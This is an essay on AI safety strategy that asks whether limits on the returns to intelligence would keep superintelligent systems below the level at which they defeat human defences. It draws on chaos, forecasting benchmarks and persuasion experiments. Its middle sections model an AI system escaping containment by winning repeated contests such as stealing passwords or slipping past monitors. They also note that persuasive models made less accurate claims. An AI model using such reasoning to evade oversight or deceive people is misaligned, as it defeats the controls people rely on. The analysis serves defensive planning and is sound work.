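# What a Ceiling on the Returns to Intelligence Would Mean for AI Safety Strategy

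## What does a ceiling on the returns to intelligence mean?

The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent can achieve when its intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. A ceiling on those returns is a level of achievement in some domain that further intelligence cannot raise, or raises only negligibly. Tic-tac-toe has a ceiling because a careful child can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

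The idea matters to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because the field's worst scenarios involve a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who describe these scenarios often assume that such a system would also be far more powerful. Heninger and Johnson (2023) question that assumption in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, arguing that some domains have a low ceiling on what even unlimited cognitive ability could achieve. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the broader claim that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world settings, so computation alone is unlikely to confer near-omniscient power.

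The term "marginal returns" comes from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help once the planes run out. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, used that example to argue that people should consider the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. He takes a middle position, rejecting both the view that a superhuman system would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little.

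### Three claims that sound alike

"There is a limit to intelligence" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

A ceiling on the returns to intelligence can mean that intelligence itself has a maximum, as it does under one formal definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a measure that scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approach that score. The maximum is so high that it offers little comfort. According to the report, AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted.

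A ceiling can also mean that the power gained from intelligence levels off, which is the claim about returns. Systems may keep getting smarter indefinitely, but further improvements add less and less power.

A ceiling can also mean that progress in AI stalls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the main reason to expect a stall, which is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research effort than the last. Confusingly, this is also discussed in terms of "returns". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue, meaning roughly how much intelligence a machine gains by working on its own design. Those returns could be poor even if the returns to intelligence in medicine or war stayed excellent. In that case nobody would have a smarter system, even though one would be formidable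 if built.

People do confuse a stall in AI progress with a ceiling on the returns to intelligence. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that Amodei's essay gives no argument for AI progress stopping at the level of top humans. But in a footnote on this point, Amodei says he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly and its effect to level off. The difference matters a lot for safety, because a stall lasts only until somebody finds a way around it, whereas a true ceiling on returns would hold however intelligent the systems became.

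### Where a ceiling could come from

The clearest case is a chaotic system, in which small uncertainties about the present state grow exponentially with time. *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through the example of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a level, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between disks is at least 5 centimetres.

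Two possible paths for the ball, a tiny distance *d* apart, strike the curved disk at points where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least *d*/R. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so the outgoing paths diverge by at least 2*d*/R. After the ball crosses the gap L, the paths are at least (2L/R) × *d* apart. With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by about 5, and N bounces multiply it by about 5^N.

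Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre. After twelve bounces, that uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk squarely or miss it. Quantum mechanics limits how much better instruments can help, since measuring the position more precisely makes the velocity less certain. Even before that limit, the gains are small. A player who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces ahead, and improving the measurement a millionfold, to atomic precision, adds only nine more. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

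This proves a limit on prediction for one kind of motion. Skill at pinball still matters, as Heninger makes clear, because professional players catch the ball on the flippers and aim it up ramps that return it safely, avoiding the chaotic part of the board altogether. The statistics of a chaotic system are also often predictable, even when its exact path is not. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* raises a sharper objection, pointing out that chaotic systems are "steerable systems". If a tiny difference now makes a large difference later, an agent that knows the dynamics and the current state can get large effects from tiny pushes. That condition is hard to meet, because the difficulty with chaos is that one does not know the state precisely enough. Still, an agent that can measure and correct as it goes only needs to predict one or two bounces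 at a time, rather than twelve in advance.

A real ceiling may also be somewhere other than where people put it. Meteorologists have long held that chaos limits detailed weather forecasts to about two weeks, a figure that goes back to a 1966 estimate from an early model of the atmosphere. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts best fitted the weather that followed. Over 732 start times in 2020, this cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a subset of longer runs some skill lasted to about 33 days. They chose the starting conditions with hindsight, which forecasters don't have. When they fed the same conditions to a second model, the error fell by at most 21%, so much of the correction probably offsets GraphCast's own faults. The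 result makes two weeks look like a poor estimate of the ceiling, though chaos still limits forecasts.

Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle, and it would remain even with perfect measurements. Some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find their state at step one million is to work through every step before it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) makes this precise and proves that no computation of such a process's *n*th state can be faster than the simulation itself. A faster computer can still run the same steps sooner, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes. Stephen Wolfram, the scientist most closely associated with the idea, writes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility",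 features of its behaviour that do allow a shortcut. This counts against a simple ceiling, because science consists largely of finding these pockets, and a bigger mind might hold more of them at once.

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the outcome is partly random or unmeasurable. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nothing anyone can observe would narrow this down. Forecasts are scored by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an average error of 0.21, while a mediocre one says 60% and has an average error of 0.22. Almost all of the mediocre forecaster's error is irreducible, so more skill would barely help. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind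 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think trained humans are already close to this kind of limit at forecasting geopolitical events and at persuading people to act against their own interests. This is an empirical claim that could be wrong, because the amount of irreducible error depends on what the predictor can observe. A system that reads more sources, or reads them better, may be able to forecast 90% with good reason where a human could only say 70%.

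Thinking faster can't shorten some delays. Cells divide at their own speed, clinical trials take years, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a drug takes ten years to develop and nine of them are spent waiting for patients to respond, infinitely fast thought saves only one year. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which went through a similar loop of practice and improvement over two decades because crashes can do serious harm. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulated an agent slowed by noise and experiments, and found that raising its intelligence from an already superintelligent level to the top of the scale made it finish only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast.

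Resources also run short, including energy, materials, data, and the capacity to build things. Amodei observes that particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. He expects this constraint, like the one on experiments, to loosen over time, because intelligence can help design a bigger accelerator or a laboratory test that replaces an animal trial. The limits set by physical laws will not loosen. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, but concede that it is hard to determine from such limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

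### Levelling off, and how to measure it

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what could end an intelligence explosion, the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The philosopher Toby Ord lists six levels at which it might saturate:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments, could lose a game in which the other side starts with the advantage, and might face prediction problems that it could not solve.
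- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** The best possible algorithms and hardware would still, for a very long time, have only one star to draw on.
- **The hardware paradigm.** The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.
- **The algorithmic paradigm.** The best neural network may do much less with its computing power than some other design could.
- **Training data.** Some skills leave too little trace in the data that developers have or could collect.
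- **Earlier limits.** The AI that starts the process may have flaws that end it sooner.

A ceiling on returns, as used here, is a limit of intelligence itself. A process that stops because silicon chips can't be improved further has only stalled, because another kind of chip could restart it.

The usual mathematical picture of levelling off is the logistic curve. If A stands for an AI system's capability, and its rate of growth is

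dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

then A grows exponentially while it is small, because the second term hardly counts. As A rises the second term catches up, and when A reaches K the two cancel and growth stops. K is the height of the plateau. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k(1 − A/K), which shows how little warning there is: at 1% of the plateau growth proceeds at 99% of its original pace, and even at a tenth of the plateau it proceeds at 90%. Measurements from the early part of the curve therefore say almost nothing about K. The equation describes capability over time, so on its own it is a model of progress. For returns one would put intelligence on the horizontal axis and achievement on the vertical, and the curve could flatten there while AI progress raced on.

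Whether a curve flattens at all can depend on the units. Ord gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes. If one measures the average time between failures, the figure may shoot up to infinity. If one measures reliability, the share of answers that are right, the same improvement merely brings it to 100%. To see why the choice matters, take a plan of 1,000 steps in which one mistake anywhere ruins everything, and suppose that mistakes strike independently:

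| Reliability per step | Average steps between failures | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% |

Measured by the left-hand column alone, returns nearly vanish after 99%, but over the same range the plan goes from hopeless to nearly certain to succeed. Chess has a similar ambiguity. Progress by chess programs looks roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that returns have levelled off is therefore incomplete without a scale, and for safety the scale ought to be the outcome that people fear or want, regardless of what a benchmark measures.

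### Different ceilings for different domains

The ceiling also differs from task to task. Chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and no waiting for experiments, and programs now play far better than the best humans. In weather forecasting, the limits come from measurement and chaos. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and although logic and computational complexity limit it, nothing suggests that those limits are near what humans can prove. The ceiling on persuasion is harder to estimate. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely over the long term. But a persuader can watch the reaction and try again, so the point about steering applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect relatively few real-world cognitive tasks to be like chess, where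 human limitations, notably in speed, let AI pull far ahead. They may well be right, but even a few such tasks could be enough to cause trouble if breaking into computers were one of them.

The question for safety is whether a ceiling would protect people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it could, because AI systems would be much easier to control if they were not meaningfully more capable than humans working with AI assistance. This inference depends on where the ceiling lies relative to people and their defences, and in which domains. For example, an AI system that cannot predict next month's weather better than a meteorologist might still be able to defeat every safeguard around it.

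## Where would the ceiling have to lie to keep people safe?

A ceiling protects people only if it lies below the danger level, the level of capability at which an AI system could defeat the defences that exist at the time. A system below that level can still do damage, but it cannot defeat all of those defences. If the ceiling lies above the danger level, a sufficiently intelligent system can defeat them, even if some greater achievement is impossible.

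Discussions of the subject usually compare the ceiling with human ability. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), the research group AI Impacts reasons that if people were close to the ceiling on many skills, perhaps with help from narrow AI, they might not be at much of a disadvantage against a superintelligence that tried to take control. If they were far from the ceiling on many important skills, the disadvantage would be serious. The human standard here is the assisted-human level, which is what skilled people achieve in teams, with tools and AI systems they can trust. This level rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues avoid that problem by tying their standard to a fixed date. Their superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

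The danger level can lie above or below the assisted-human level. A burglar who knows more about locks than any guard still fails if the vault takes six hours to drill and a guard walks past every hour. But a company whose security engineers are better than the hackers attacking it may still lose, because it has to protect ten thousand computers and the hackers need to break into only one.

A low ceiling in one domain protects people only if every workable plan for causing a disaster depends on ability in that domain. Suppose that no AI system can persuade people much better than a good salesman can. That blocks a plan that depends on talking a guard into opening a door, but not a plan to hack the lock.

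### Near, moderately above or far above

The height of the ceiling affects how well three strategies could work. Containment limits what an AI system can reach, know and do, whatever its goals. In a balance among AI systems, no system or coalition can overpower the rest. Institutional checks, such as courts, audits and required second signatures, limit what any one actor can do.

If the ceiling is near the assisted-human level, all three have good prospects. Reviewers can follow what a contained system is doing, because a well-equipped team could think of any trick it might use. Developers who fall behind can catch up because the leader's system cannot become more capable, which favours a balance. Courts and auditors face opponents about as clever as the companies and criminals they already deal with. Even the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concedes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal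 Technology* that control might work indefinitely if AI systems stayed minimally intelligent and did not act as agents, though it expects them to go far beyond that point.

A ceiling at the level of the best humans would still be less safe than it sounds, because it would not limit how many copies of a system could run or how fast they could work. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post imagines a system equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at 100 times human speed and working together. None of them would need to be better than the best human at anything. A ceiling would protect people from such a system only if it limited what the whole group could achieve.

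If the ceiling is moderately above the assisted-human level, an AI system would usually beat its overseers in a single contest but would sometimes lose. Containment could work if escape required many separate successes and people noticed the failures. A balance of power would be harder to keep, since whoever reached the ceiling first would have a real advantage until others reached it too. Institutions could no longer rely on officials to detect misleading arguments from an AI system, and would have to insist on evidence that officials could check themselves.

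A ceiling far above the assisted-human level would give people almost no protection. Containment and institutional checks would work only while AI systems remained below the danger level, which is why the AI Futures Project regards control as a way to gain time in the early stages. AI systems at the same high ceiling might still balance one another, but people would have no part in that balance and would depend on the systems' aims. One participant in the LessWrong thread *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* holds that it may be acceptable for weaker systems to be misaligned (to pursue aims their developers and users did not intend), but that the most powerful systems at any given time have to be aligned.

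### How a moderate advantage adds up

The middle case is the hardest to judge by intuition, so it helps to put numbers on it. The formula behind Elo ratings converts the gap between two players into the stronger one's chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400))

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to contests between an AI system and its overseer, and model how skill at one task depends on general intelligence. Below some threshold the system cannot do the task at all. Above it, the system's rating rises in a straight line until a second threshold, where it stops rising, which they call task saturation. They found this pattern in a game where two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and the first to say "21" wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and better models wrote better programs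 until they found the winning strategy, which could not be improved.

The ceiling in a domain is this upper plateau. In the example below, the gap is the plateau minus the defenders' rating, so it is the largest advantage an AI system could have over them. Suppose the system can escape only by winning ten contests in a row, such as stealing a password or slipping past a monitor, and it gets up to fifty tries.

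| Gap in the AI system's favour | Wins one contest | Wins ten in a row | Succeeds at least once in fifty tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 200 | 76% | 6% | 96% |
| 400 | 91% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% | over 99.9% |

At a gap of 200, the system wins three contests out of four but wins ten in a row only 6% of the time. The defenders look fairly safe against a single attempt that requires ten straight wins, but if the system can make fifty independent attempts, it has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

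The numbers are illustrative, since there are no Elo ratings for escaping from a data centre. They also assume that the contests and tries are independent, and if they aren't, the system's chances could be higher or lower. If all ten contests depend on the same weakness, such as a monitor that misreads one kind of code, a system that wins the first will probably win the rest, and at a gap of 200 its chance on a single try could approach 76%. But if all fifty tries depend on the same weakness and the defenders have already fixed it, they will all fail, and fifty tries are hardly better than one. Defenders may also learn from each failed attempt.

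### Raising the danger level

People can change two things in this example: how many contests the system has to win, and how many tries it gets. Both affect the danger level. Suppose that people will accept a 1% chance that the system ever succeeds. The danger level is then the gap at which its chance reaches 1%, and the same formula gives these values:

| Contests to win in a row | Danger level with one try | Danger level with fifty tries |
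|---|---|---|
| Ten | 93 | −51 |
| Twenty | 235 | 110 |

With one try, doubling the number of contests raises the danger level from 93 points above the defenders to 235, so a ceiling at 200 would protect people after the change but not before. The negative figure means that a system with fifty tries at winning ten contests is too dangerous even when it is slightly weaker than its overseers. People therefore have some control over whether a ceiling protects them, but their influence fades as the ceiling rises. At a gap of 800, doubling the number of contests cuts the system's chance of success on one try only from 91% to 82%.

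Real defences can work in a similar way. A chokepoint is a step that nobody can complete without a separate approval or a physical action. In the simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adding chokepoints to a digital task cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over a random one from 77.2 to 18.0 times. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, suggest that AI tools could help people prove mathematically that far more software is secure, which would protect it against human attackers too.

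Chess gives a rough picture of how a handicap offsets skill. Leela Chess Zero is an engine far stronger than any human, and its developers have trained versions of it to start without some of its pieces. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), a version that started a knight down won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew 2 and lost 2. At a later tournament, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the engine played five games two knights down. It won one, lost one and drew three, one because of a computer crash, for a performance rating of only 1743, roughly that of a good club player. Five games are very few, but they suggest a big enough handicap can bring even this engine within reach of ordinary players. The handicap does have to be big, since people who started with an extra rook still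 needed to play almost perfectly to win.

The size of a safe handicap is also easy to misjudge. In the LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, an amateur reported that Stockfish, another top engine, could not reliably win when it started without its queen. Commenters pointed out that Stockfish assumes its opponent will play perfectly, so it does not set traps for a weak one. A version of Leela trained against a model of strong human players later did far better at the same odds. Anyone who had used Stockfish to choose a safe handicap would therefore have set it too low. A safety team could make the same mistake by testing its defences against an AI system that had never been trained to beat them.

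The comparison with chess can understate the advantages of either side. Chess players take turns, so an engine gains little from thinking faster, but elsewhere a fast agent could make many moves for each one its opponent makes. People, however, could start with a much larger advantage than a queen. As the amateur notes, an AI system caught early in its plot might face all the world's armies while still relying on people for electricity.

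### Is the ceiling near human level?

Those who place the ceiling near human level argue that science, commerce and government have already found most of the world's usable patterns. Plans depend on predictions, which depend on patterns. If they are right, a superintelligence that tried to take over would soon need to predict something chaotic, and it would do no better than anyone else. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites the limited supply of reliable information as a related reason for diminishing returns.

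Barak and Edelman extend this argument to long-term planning. They accept that AI systems will surpass people at many tasks, including software engineering and hacking. But they think the contest that matters is between an AI system with long-term goals and people assisted by short-term AI systems. A short-term system writes a program or designs a bridge, and people can judge the result on its own merits. Taking over the world requires planning over years and among many actors. They argue that the world is so unpredictable over such long horizons that the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI engineer might therefore dominate a human engineer without AI tools, but an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with AI advisers.

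Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Mayors scored about 0.6 above. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

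AI Impacts has another explanation for the Swedish figures. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and a firm that has to trade one off against the other will not end up with the highest scorers. Good rules of thumb are also hard to find and use, so a more intelligent agent could still have better ones. AI Impacts concludes that the argument points to a smaller difference in skill than people might expect, but does not show that the difference is close to zero. This seems right. The data also cover only the narrow range of human ability, and returns that look flat within that range could rise again well beyond it.

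Barak and Edelman do not expect such a rise, based on universality, a result from the theory of computing. Once a machine passes a certain threshold of complexity, it can in principle compute anything that any other machine can, and a system made of such machines is limited by its total resources. They think humanity passed a similar threshold long ago, so progress now depends on how well people combine their efforts. But universality doesn't account for speed, and one universal machine may need a thousand years for a calculation that another finishes in a day.

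A takeover might not need a long-range plan. An AI system could take its opportunities one at a time, using short-term skills such as hacking, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. The outcome would then depend on whether the defenders had AI systems that were equally skilled and that people could trust.

The broader claim, that people have already found most of the usable regularity, would also have ruled out past human progress. In 1600, weather, disease and harvests were unpredictable, and a thoughtful person might have concluded that planning had gone about as far as it could. Yet Barak and Edelman themselves credit the scientific revolution with a roughly 10,000-fold increase in economic output, which people achieved with the same brains as before. Anyone who makes the claim today has to explain what has since made it true. They also have to reconcile it with the progress most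 people expect from human science, which depends on finding new regularities.

Chaos is a bigger obstacle to predicting than to acting. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright, where its position is easy to predict. Good pinball players avoid the chaos, and a commenter on Heninger's post objects that his pinball example therefore does not show a ceiling on performance. Chaos also helps defenders, because steering a chaotic system takes continual intervention and other agents with quicker feedback can cancel the pushes, as a participant in the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post points out. Controlling the weather, for example, would take daily adjustments, according to AI Impacts. An AI system that lost contact with a chaotic system it was steering would soon lose control of it, which is a point in favour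 of containment.

The AI Futures Project accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at human level. It uses forecasting, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, to argue that an observer would have taken professional pundits as the limit in 1980, the best individual forecasters in 2010, and teams of those forecasters in 2020. Treating the current record as the limit is like timing the fastest human runner and concluding that nothing can go faster.

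Falling records show that earlier guesses about the limit were wrong, but not how much improvement is still possible. The men's 100 metres record fell many times between 1912 and 2009, but by only about one second in total. The AI Futures Project grants that forecasting is more likely to be near its maximum than, say, energy generation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. In *The Problem* (2024), it points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, that evolution did not design brains for science, and that the width of the birth canal limited how large brains could grow. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. These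 facts are good evidence that intelligence does not stop at the human level, but weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence, because hardly anyone doubts that extra intelligence helps in games like Go and chess.

Neither side settles whether the ceiling lies below the danger level. The case for a low ceiling shows that some useful predictions are beyond any intelligence, and Barak and Edelman are right to compare AI systems with people who have AI help. But a ceiling protects people only if it blocks every route to disaster, and their argument doesn't show that unpredictability does this. The replies show that there is no general reason to expect ceilings at human level, but not how far above it the ceilings are. A ceiling 200 points above the defenders could be safe or disastrous, depending on how many contests an AI system had to win and how many tries it got.

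## What do AI results of 2025 and 2026 show about where the ceiling lies?

The dispute over human-level ceilings has produced at least one testable prediction. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They admit that it is hard to know how much allowance to make for minor human failings. If a forecaster is consistently a little overconfident, for example, a machine could win just by avoiding that error, without foreseeing anything the forecaster missed.

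AI systems have improved a great deal since then. If the ceiling in these two domains is near human level, the systems should catch up with people and then stop improving.

### Forecasting

The most direct test comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each season it puts the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to many bots, which are programs that use language models to gather news and estimate probabilities. It then combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and the ten best bots' answers into another, usually by taking the median. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, both teams answered the same 99 questions about events in the next few months, on topics including elections, geopolitics, business, health, science and sport.

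The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a team leads by roughly 20 points if it gives the actual outcome 61% and the other team gives it 50%. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to about 50.1% against 50%.

| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
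| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The lead in the second quarter of 2025 was too large to put down to chance, since Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29 points. The latest lead could easily be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would usually end up further apart than these two did.

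AI systems also took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the same contest a year earlier, a bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But winning the Cup means beating individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking mainly of teams. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, also notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

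AI has not outperformed people on the comparison that best fits the prediction. But it erased their 20-point lead in about a year, and the prediction now depends on AI not overtaking them.

One would expect a tie at this point whether or not there is a ceiling. If human teams are already close to the limit, the bots' scores rise to that limit and stay there. If the limit is much higher, the bots' scores still equal the human teams' at the moment they pass them. The bots gained one point between spring and summer 2026, which is well within the range of luck (p = 0.784).

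Results from later seasons could distinguish these possibilities. If there is a ceiling, the gap should stay near zero even as the underlying models get better at other things. The bots should pull ahead and keep extending their lead, as chess programs did, if the curve is still rising. But detecting a small lead would take many questions. In spring 2026 the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way on 99 questions. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, cutting it to 1 point would take about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 seasons of that size.

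Comparing two teams' forecasts may be a quicker test. If both teams had reached the limit and had access to the same news, they would give the same probability on every question. The teams of spring 2026 did not. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The margin of error implies that the teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and giving it 50%. At least one team was therefore short of the limit. Averaging the two teams' forecasts could show whether both were. If one team had reached the limit, mixing in the other's forecasts should make its own worse, so an average that reliably beat both teams would mean that both were short of it.

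A comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records, has the same ambiguity and further problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is fair. It matters here because the prediction was about teams. The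 institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A more serious problem is that the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. An AI system that relies on that price will score near human level wherever the ceiling is. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) measured the price's effect in *The Copier Line*. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

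Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. If that lead is real, even a price that pools many people's knowledge is not at the ceiling. The ceiling also moves as news arrives. Across 3,175 questions, prices ten days newer had about 9% less error, so some of the error that nobody could have removed on the earlier date could be removed by the later one.

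There are other reasons to think forecasters can improve. De Neufville points out that bots still cannot open some web pages that people can read, which should be fairly easy to fix, and that a bot can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, also compared a start-up's AI with Wall Street's estimates of company earnings. The AI won 40 times out of 50, which would happen less than once in 80,000 tries if each contest were a coin toss. Analysts may have reasons to publish estimates that companies can beat, so the result may reflect their incentives more than the AI's skill, but it does show that a professional consensus can be some way from the limit.

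People and machines can also perform equally well because they share a blind spot. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of the year. One forecast cannot establish a pattern, and Alexander notes that some experts see no general problem. But if the pattern is real, the best human and AI forecasters performed equally well while remaining well below the ceiling.

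He also reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Planning relies on conditional forecasts, because an agent has to compare what would happen under each action it could take. AI systems may therefore be worse at planning than their tie on ordinary questions suggests.

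### Persuasion

Researchers have run far larger experiments on persuasion, but these test the prediction less directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three survey experiments in which 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared models of different sizes, eight persuasion strategies and three kinds of additional training meant to make the models more persuasive.

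Larger models changed people's minds slightly more. A tenfold increase in scale added about 1.6 percentage points to the shift in opinion. At that rate, another 10 points would take more than a millionfold increase, the same kind of logarithmic return as in the pinball example. Additional training did more, raising the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of strategy raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive combination shifted opinions by about 16 points on average. The methods that worked best led the models to make more factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate.

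This is weak evidence for a ceiling. The returns to scale are low, but persuasiveness still rises with model size, and training can make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger. An experiment with one generation of models cannot settle whether the gains from training would soon run out.

Changing someone's opinion is also much easier than getting them to make sacrifices for it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants talked with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 or Grok 4, which argued against their existing view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants, while a comparison group watched an unrelated video. Participants gave their views immediately afterwards. Someone who tells a survey that the minimum wage should be $15 gives up nothing by saying so, and may think differently a week later.

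Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to the earlier tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Some of those tests only asked people whether they believed a claim. Others asked them to give up something small, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without an AI system asking them to. In a proper test, an AI system would try to persuade participants to give up something they really wanted to keep, and skilled human persuaders would try the same with similar people. Few ethics boards would allow very high stakes, so this half of the prediction may stay untested for a long time, and a safety plan should not count on it.

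Even if the prediction is right, it would limit only how often a persuader succeeds. Fraudsters already talk people out of their savings. An AI system that succeeded in one conversation out of 10,000, which may be no better than a human fraudster, would defraud about 100 people in a million conversations.

### Mathematics, hacking and long software tasks

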